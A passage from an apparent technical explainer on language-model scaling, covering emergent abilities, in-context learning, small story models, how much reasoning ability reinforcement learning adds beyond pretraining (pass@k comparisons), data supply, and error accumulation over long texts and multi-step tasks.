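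Strict scoring is often the right choice, though. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so for someone who needs phone numbers, the model does go from useless to useful over a narrow range of sizes. Smoother scores don't necessarily help forecast when this will happen. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling test, a score based on the number of wrong tokens improved at first, then leveled off, and was only weakly related to how often the model got the whole word right.

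### Thresholds that remain

Some abilities still improve suddenly even when researchers score the tests differently. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were small models trained on a lot of text or large ones trained on less.

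On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved as soon as loss began to fall. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school math problems in both languages, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed. (This figure depends on the training text and how it was split into tokens, so it isn't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.974.) For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can reveal small improvements, and found the same threshold. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions probably doesn't explain the delay, because the reading test had the same format and its scores rose from the start.

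But a threshold like this could appear even if nothing sudden happens inside the model. Suppose an exam question depends on five pieces of knowledge, and a model missing any of them guesses among four options. If it has each piece independently with probability q, it answers correctly with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × q⁵. That is 27% when q is 0.5 and 69% when q is 0.9. Schaeffer and colleagues described how probabilities multiply across the tokens of a longer answer, and they can also multiply when the answer is a single token.

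Better evidence of real jumps comes from training the same small model repeatedly with different random starting weights. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) did this with models that learned addition and were then tested on longer sums than those in their training. Even on a continuous measure, the models fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly between success and failure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that scoring explains only some of the reported jumps, and that it is an open question which of the others reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

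Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found steps inside the loss curve itself. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on individual tokens of a separate text throughout training. The loss on a typical token stayed high for a while, fell over a fairly short period and then stayed low. They described each token's loss at training step t with the S-shaped curve

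loss(t) ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), τ is the step at the middle of the fall and λ sets how steep the fall is. The falls have much the same shape and differ mainly in when they happen. The model learns many tokens early and fewer and fewer later on, so the separate falls add up to a smooth average. This also held when the researchers varied the amount of text or the size of the model, in more than 110 training runs altogether.

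On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then those from math and factual material, and finally those from worked reasoning and code. It also learned tokens later if predicting them required more of the preceding text. Gwern Branwen had predicted roughly this order, with reasoning near the end. In three training runs with different random starts, the model learned a given token at about the same time, so the order isn't an accident of one run. Wang and colleagues used this to make a model's loss fall 11% faster, by showing it more of the documents whose tokens it was about to learn.

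When the loss on one token falls suddenly, the model may have learned only a common phrase rather than a new ability. But the finding removes one reason to doubt sudden learning, since a smooth loss curve is compatible with millions of small jumps.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Most of the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed depend on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input, which came as a surprise in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model a few solved examples of a task followed by a new case to complete. The model often continued the pattern correctly, though nobody had trained it specifically to do so. Its weights didn't change, so whatever it picked up from the examples lasted only as long as they stayed in its input. Across eight models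 with 125 million to 175 billion weights, examples generally helped the larger ones more.

In one test, GPT-3 had to recover a word after random punctuation marks or spaces were inserted between its letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with many. Hardly any web pages contain this puzzle, so the model seems to have learned it from the prompt. It did not learn to reverse words, even with many examples.

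Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns new tasks in this way or recognizes tasks from its training. They thought this varied by task, with word puzzles closer to new learning, while translation had to rely on what the model had learned in training.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues found strong evidence that models recognize a task from its examples rather than learn it from them. They gave 12 models 16 examples of each task, such as deciding whether a review is favorable, but replaced the correct answers with random ones. If the models had been learning the task from the examples, their performance should have collapsed. On average, it fell by only 2.6 percentage points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. It often fell further when the researchers replaced the possible answers with unrelated English words, or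 the example texts with random sentences. It seems that the examples mainly showed what kind of text to expect and which answers to choose from, and that the models could already do the rest.

This explanation fits familiar tasks like judging reviews, but knowing that the answer is an English word isn't enough to solve the punctuation puzzle. GPT-J was an exception even on familiar tasks, losing nearly 10% of its classification performance when every example had a wrong answer.

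A mathematical account covers both kinds of case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as an approximation to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The model behaves as if it were weighing up which task it faces:

P(answer | examples) = Σ P(answer | task) × P(task | examples)

where the sum runs over all tasks. Suppose one task was a hundred times as common as another in training, but each example in the prompt fits the rare task five times as well. After two examples the common task is still four times as likely. After three the rare one is slightly ahead (125 to 100), and after five its probability is about 97%. For a task that had no probability to start with, no number of examples would help.

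In this account, the difference between recognition and learning depends on how many tasks there are to choose from. Choosing between two tasks, such as "judge the review" and "name its topic", is recognition. If the possible tasks include every straight line on a graph, using a few points to pick the right line follows the same rule, but a statistician would call it learning.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that in-context learning should have been expected. Training text comes from many different sources, so a model can lower its loss by identifying the type of document from its opening and adjusting its later predictions. They also show that a model's in-context performance on any task is mathematically tied to the collection of tasks in its pretraining.

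According to *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), including more unusual tasks in the pretraining data helps a model pick the right one from the prompt, but makes it generalize less well when training data is limited.

At the start of 2026, models still had difficulty learning new information from the prompt. *CL-bench* (2026) tested this with 1,899 tasks that required knowledge models would not have seen in pretraining, which was supplied in 500 documents. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. It had undergone extensive post-training, so pretraining alone can't explain its low score.

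### Coherent stories from very small models

Larger models trained on web text wrote more coherently, at least over short passages. Brown and colleagues showed people news articles of about 200 words and asked whether a person or a model had written each one. Readers were right 76% of the time for the smallest GPT-3 model and 52% for the largest, barely better than chance. The result for the largest model was the same with articles of about 500 words, but the researchers noted that GPT-3 still contradicted itself and lost coherence in longer passages.

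A large model might be necessary because coherent English is hard, or because the web covers so many subjects. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) separated these explanations by keeping the English and removing most of the subjects. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would know. To vary the stories, they required each one to include a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from a list of about 1,500 words. They then trained models with roughly 1 million to 80 million weights on these stories, had the models complete about 50 new story openings, and used GPT-4 to grade the completions out of 10.

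The table shows some of the grades. Width is the number of values a model uses to represent each token. All the TinyStories models listed have eight processing layers.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency with the beginning | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, width 64 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| TinyStories, width 128 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| TinyStories, width 256 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| TinyStories, width 768 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
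| GPT-2, 774 million weights | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

The model of width 256 has fewer than 10 million weights, but it beat a version of GPT-2 about 80 times larger on all three grades. In one prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs. She asks her mother for a dog, her mother refuses, "so instead" she asks for something, and the model continues the story. A model with 2.5 million weights had her ask for a dog again, while one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, had her father bring a Chihuahua.

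Larger models still did better on these simple stories. As size increased, grammar stopped improving before consistency did, and single-layer models failed every prompt that tested whether they could keep track of the story. Eldan and Li compared the models' output with the training stories and found that it was varied and did not depend on memorized text.

A model therefore doesn't need billions of weights to keep a short story coherent. How many it needs depends on how much of the world its text covers, so the sizes in Wei and colleagues' table partly reflect the mixture of text on the web. The small models had an advantage over GPT-2 because they were trained only on the style of story being tested, which made up little of GPT-2's training text. Much larger models had also written those training stories, so the small models' coherence still depended partly on scale. The experiment also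 can't show how large a model must be to write as coherently about tax law, football and organic chemistry.

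## How much of today's ability comes from pretraining alone?

Researchers compare base models with their post-trained versions to find out how much of an assistant's ability came from pretraining. The results suggest that pretraining supplies most of the component skills. Reinforcement learning makes a model use those skills much more reliably, and it sometimes adds procedures that the base model could not carry out, though researchers disagree about how often.

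### Learning from scored attempts

In pretraining, the right next token is always in the text already. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works differently:

1. The model receives a problem, such as a math question with a known answer or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes several complete attempts, often 8 or 16. They differ because the choice of tokens is partly random.
3. A checking program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the tests, and scores the attempt 1 or 0.
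4. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.

A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) sets the size of the adjustment by comparing attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

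In reinforcement learning, a successful attempt may contain steps that nobody has written down. McGoldrick compares two chess programs, one trained on grandmasters' games to predict what a grandmaster would play, and one that learned by exploring games and picks the move most likely to win. Both produce one move at a time, but it would be odd to call the second a next-move predictor. Likewise, a base model's probability for a token estimates how often people would write it in that context. After reinforcement learning, the probability also depends on how well attempts containing that token scored. "Next-token predictor" still describes how a 2026 assistant produces text, but it leaves out part of what the assistant was trained to do.

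Reinforcement learning that scores each attempt 1 or 0 gets at most one bit of information from the score, even if the attempt is 6,500 tokens long. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 2.85 bits per token, ordinary text of that length carries about 18,500 bits, although much of this is unpredictable noise. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that learning so little from each attempt is one reason reinforcement learning uses so much computation. He had heard that companies were already using more computation for it than for pretraining.

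The gains from reinforcement learning can still be large. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard math contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read. For the released model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes adding training on thousands of conversational examples before reinforcement learning, then more training on examples and a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness.

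Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came entirely from later training. Even if this is right, it explains only the differences between these models, not how much the shared base model contributed to all of them.

### At least one success in k tries

An average score can't distinguish a model that solves every problem one time in ten from one that always solves a tenth of them. Researchers therefore allow k attempts and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

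pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's pass@k on a test is the average over all the problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a base model solves six problems out of ten 10% of the time each, and never solves the other four. Here are three possible effects of training:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 34% | 60% |
| The six problems rise to 80% each | 48% | 60% | 60% |
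| Five rise to 80%, but the sixth falls to 0% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| The six rise to 80%, and a seventh rises from 0% to 5% | 48.5% | 63% | 70% |

If training only raises the success rate on the six problems from 10% to 80%, pass@1 is eight times higher but pass@256 doesn't change, because the model solves the same problems as before. Researchers call this sharpening. If the trained model can no longer solve one of the six, it still beats the base model with one attempt but does worse with 256. Learning to solve a seventh problem hardly affects pass@1 but clearly raises pass@256.

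Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for math, programming and questions about images. For math, they mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

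A wrong argument can still end with the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. They looked at 25 school math problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers. They concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on what this kind of training can achieve.

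Distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions from a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every k tested. Further training can therefore add reasoning that a model lacked, at least when another model already has it.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a smaller model. It tested the base model on 29 school math problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29.

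### How often does the base model really overtake?

Some of these reversals may be noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can do, partly because pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 in its experiment. On a 30-problem test, that would be a difference of one problem.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested nine publicly released models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Yang counted a reversal as real only if there was statistical evidence that the trained model led at some k and trailed at a larger one. Only one model passed, and only narrowly, and none passed after a correction for the number of models tested. Limits on answer length also affected the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit on 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version on 12.2%.

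Yang then used a longer limit and 1,060 competition problems that had not appeared in the models' reinforcement learning. Two models with 1.5 billion weights did fall behind their base model, at some point between 11 and 63 attempts. Two with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also found that size matters. On AIME problems, its 32-billion-weight trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts.

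Even where the reversals were real, most hard problems had become easier. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, one base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why ordinary training can lose problems in this way. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it keeps making the model's answers less varied. In the last three quarters of one training run, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and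 colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. (This needs a scoring rule that makes failed attempts less likely even when all of them fail, which GRPO's does not.)

They also found that ordinary training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these gains may not be new abilities, since a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256. Still, the result means that average performance can fall even when training produces real gains on some problems.

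### Better answers from the same base model

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's likely answers even more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve much the same without further training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling, which favors answers that were already likely.

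Sharpening whole answers differs from sharpening each token separately, which is known as sampling at low temperature. Suppose opening A has probability 0.4 and leads to a single answer, while opening B has probability 0.6, divided equally between two answers. With an exponent of 4, sharpening the first token gives weights of 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so B is chosen 84% of the time. Sharpening whole answers gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and B a weight of 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162, so A is chosen 61% of the time. Sharpening whole answers can therefore avoid a probable opening when no single answer that follows it is very probable.

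Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities. After ten rounds, it adds the next part and starts again. It never checks whether an answer is correct. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

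| Method | MATH500 (competition math) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling from the base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on math problems | 78.5% | 53.7% |

On the math test, Karan and Du's method achieved 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Lowering the sampling temperature alone, which requires no extra computation, achieved 67%. Much of the apparent benefit of training therefore depended on how answers were drawn from the base model. Karan and Du's method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a way to run it 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

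The method works less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried it on AIME problems and found no consistent gain over always choosing the most likely token. They then generated answers with a base model with 4 billion weights, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%. The combination scored 18.4%, although only about 4% of its tokens came from the trained model.

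Some of those tokens look trivial, such as "Alright", which the trained model usually began with. Making the base model begin the same way raised its score to 13.2%, but most of the gain came from later substitutions. Inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the gain. The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution, but it often went wrong at a few important points.

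### Problems the base model could not solve

A base model gives every possible text some probability, so it could produce any correct answer given enough attempts. Saying that it "could already" solve a problem is therefore informative only if it means the model would succeed within a practical number of attempts.

By that definition, making old skills more reliable can create a new ability. Success rates multiply across the steps of a solution, as they do across the tokens of a long answer. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 60% of the time will almost certainly fail 256 times in a row, but at 95% per step it succeeds on about one attempt in three. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this improvement should count as a new capability even though the model has learned no new facts. Someone who calls it sharpening might agree about everything the model can do and disagree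 only about what counts as a new capability.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer case of a model learning a new procedure. The researchers adapted the puzzle game Manufactoria into a new programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. Their starting model, which had already had some post-training, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because there were no successes to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. Once the model began to produce occasional complete solutions, they switched to rewarding only those. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply. The trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles, none of which it had trained on.

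ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, found something similar by training a model for much longer than usual. Sun and colleagues report that this extended what the model could do on two-dimensional letter puzzles that its base model was bad at. But ProRL's released model was one of the two small models that did worse than their base model on Yang's competition problems. Both results can be right, because pretraining text contains a lot of competition math and very few letter puzzles of this kind.

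Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested that explanation by controlling all of their models' training data. They pretrained small models on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on these problems but never pass@128. When they applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20.

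The new ability still depended on pretraining. In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue changed the setting of the word problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning transferred the model's skills to the new setting if simple problems in that setting made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but not if they made up 0.1% or less.

Tasks with many actions provide more evidence of new abilities. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information and found that it did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts increased, but the trained models were not better at choosing individual actions. On programming tasks, the trained model chose the better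 next step in only 46.8% of situations, though this rose to 67.3% after the researchers inserted a mistake. Starting from the same mistakes, it finished 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. The pretraining loss doesn't measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes.

### The supply of text

Developers could still try to get more from pretraining, but text is limited. Under the Chinchilla guidance, a training run with a hundred times the computation of DeepSeek's largest would need about ten times as much text, or 330 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

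Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, say that the benefit of training on the same text repeatedly typically starts to fall off after about four passes. They tried having another model rewrite the text, either in different words or in another format, such as questions and answers. They rewarded the rewriting model for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source and producing text that the model being trained had not yet absorbed.

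Their new models had between 400 million and 2 billion weights and received only a tenth of the recommended amount of original text. Training on rewritten versions of that text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as repeating the original. The two larger models did better than models trained on the same amount of fresh text. Yu and Xiong conclude that developers have underused their data rather than exhausted it.

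But the rewriting model had been trained on far more text than the new models, so some of its knowledge may have leaked into the rewritten text despite the faithfulness checks. These results also don't show how well rewriting would work for a model a thousand times larger.

Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem because the model writes its own training text, but it needs suitable tasks. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said that companies had whole teams producing these tasks, and he suspected that the teams took inspiration from the tests used to judge their models. He compared the resulting models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practices for 100 hours.

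### How much less a child needs

A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 95 million by the age of 13, or roughly 125 million tokens. DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens are about 260,000 times that number. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and doesn't make some of the mistakes models make.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. Children also see and touch things, get replies when they talk, and start with brains shaped by evolution. Models learn tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, which a 13-year-old hasn't learned. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap, and they don't make more text available to developers.

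The gap in learning speed is evidence about how models learn rather than what they can do once trained, since a model that learns slowly can still end up knowing how to do algebra. The gap matters for the argument about scale because some skills appear in very little text, and a method that needs thousands of examples may never learn them from pretraining, however large the model.

### Is scale alone enough?

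In 2023, Sutskever argued that predicting text better meant understanding the world better. In November 2025, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thought a new age of research had begun. He said that pretraining data was finite, and he no longer believed that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

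His company, Safe Superintelligence, is looking for a different way for models to learn. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that the company would get Nvidia's next generation of computing hardware. According to Yu Yang (2026) in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, Sutskever said the company now had research worth scaling up. He still thinks scale matters, but he wants to scale a different method.

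The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that making models larger would not make them reliable reasoners. He has since said that pure scaling failed, and he favors combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

If Marcus means that larger pretraining runs alone did not produce today's assistants, the history supports him. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that OpenAI increased pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. OpenAI increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5 but quietly retired that model, and leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. Language models still start with next-token pretraining and have improved enormously since 2022, so anyone who took the failure of pure scaling to mean that they would stop improving was wrong.

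Other researchers think pretraining still supplies most of the ability, and much of their evidence comes from Yue and colleagues and from Karan and Du. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) accepts that longer reinforcement learning can go further, but says it builds new strategies only from skills the base model already has. The balance may be changing. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that it has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has fixed its problems with pretraining and can scale it up again.

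Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, so each stage's contribution can't be expressed as a percentage. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Almost everything that reinforcement learning achieves therefore depends on pretraining, even when the trained model can do things its base model could not.

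## Do models stay coherent over long texts and long tasks?

In March 2023, Yann LeCun argued that a model writing one token at a time is bound to drift off course if it writes for long enough. One of his slides for a debate at New York University had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model takes its own output as part of the input for the next token.)

Suppose every token has the same chance e of being a mistake that ruins the text. The chance that n tokens contain no such mistake is

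P = (1 − e)^n

This is the same calculation that showed how steady gains per token become sudden jumps on all-or-nothing tests, applied here to longer texts. In the usual example, repeated in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a 1% error rate per token gives a 100-token answer a 37% chance of being right. The chance falls to 0.004% for 1,000 tokens, or about two pages, and a lower error rate only delays the fall.

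The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere, that any error is fatal, and that the model never corrects one. It doesn't depend on how the model was trained. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the problem comes mainly from writing one token at a time, so it would apply equally to an assistant trained with reinforcement learning. The paper treats this problem as separate from the worry that a model may never learn to plan.

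In the comments on *larger language models may disappoint you*, janus had already used the formula in 2021 to reach the optimistic conclusion that small gains per token would make long tasks possible. In reply, nost said that an odd word choice in ordinary writing is not an instant failure. But both thought odd choices could compound, because GPT-3 could not take back what it had written and treated its own guesses as settled.

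### What repair changes

Suppose that a model notices a share r of its errors and repairs them before they do any damage. Only the others are fatal, so

P = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

If a model makes errors on 1% of tokens and repairs 90% of those errors, a 1,000-token answer succeeds 37% of the time, compared with 0.004% without repairs. The chance of success still falls toward zero as the text gets longer, but repairs allow the text to be ten times longer for the same chance of success.

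The conclusion changes more if the model can repair an error at any later point. Suppose that a text that has gone wrong has a chance c of getting back on course with each new token. The chance that it is on course after n tokens is then

P = c/(c + e) + e/(c + e) × (1 − c − e)^n

The second term disappears as n grows, leaving only the first, which doesn't depend on length. With c at 10% and e at 1%, the text is on course 91% of the time, however long it gets.

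| Assumption (1% of tokens are errors) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 90% of errors repaired at once | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% of errors repaired at once | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10% chance of recovery at each later token | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The last row allows for errors along the way, which are acceptable in a program that someone can debug but not in a bank transfer.

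Arbuzov and colleagues dispute the assumption that errors are equally likely at every token. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context, and they argue that nearby words make the rest easy to predict. If errors occur only at these key tokens, at a rate of 1%, a 1,000-token text has a 40% chance of containing no errors. They also suggest that the number of key tokens may stop growing as a text gets longer, which would make a long text about as reliable as a medium-length one. The 9% figure doesn't support this, because if the share stays fixed, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the text's length. A 10,000-token text would then have a 0.01% chance of containing no errors.

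Theory doesn't settle whether errors build up in real models. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites a result that next-token training can avoid this buildup entirely, but only if the model can represent the true probabilities.

### Carrying out a plan of many steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how errors build up on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

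The researchers had Qwen3 models and Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Larger models lasted for many more turns, even though most of the smaller ones could already do a single step. LeCun's formula helps explain why. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s satisfies p^H = s, so

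H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a 69-step task with a 50% success rate. At 99.5% accuracy per step, the length rises to 138 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. The gain from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

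In practice, p did not stay constant. The models became less accurate at individual additions as a run went on, even when Sinha and colleagues ignored mistakes carried over from earlier totals. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. When the record contained no wrong answers, models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect, so the length of the input did not explain their decline. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the models made, and using a larger model did not prevent this.

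An error therefore makes later errors more likely in these models, which is worse than the independent errors LeCun assumed. We would expect this from pretraining, because text full of mistakes usually continues with more mistakes, and here the earlier mistakes were apparently the model's own.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, as reinforcement learning had trained them to, didn't have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. It may also have helped that the models' earlier reasoning was no longer in their context, so they worked out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

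Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. The researchers tested how many words a model could handle at once while still getting the total right 80% of the time. No model that answered directly could handle more than six words. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. A model that can run code has little need to do this by itself, since a ten-line program could handle millions.

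### Consistent errors and random errors

Trying again is useful only if a model doesn't make the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models each question at least 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. The researchers define error-incoherence as

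error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, which is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9. But its average answer is 10, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. Hägele and colleagues applied the same idea to the probabilities models assigned to multiple-choice options, and to the pass-or-fail results of tests run on their code.

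This is a narrow meaning of incoherence, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score. Error-incoherence can also rise as the model becomes more accurate. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 1, the total error drops from 12 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 25% to 50%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error was random. Longer attempts at the same question were about as accurate as shorter ones but more erratic, so the pattern isn't just due to harder questions taking more reasoning.

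Models may reason for longer when they are already uncertain, so long reasoning doesn't necessarily cause random errors. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4.

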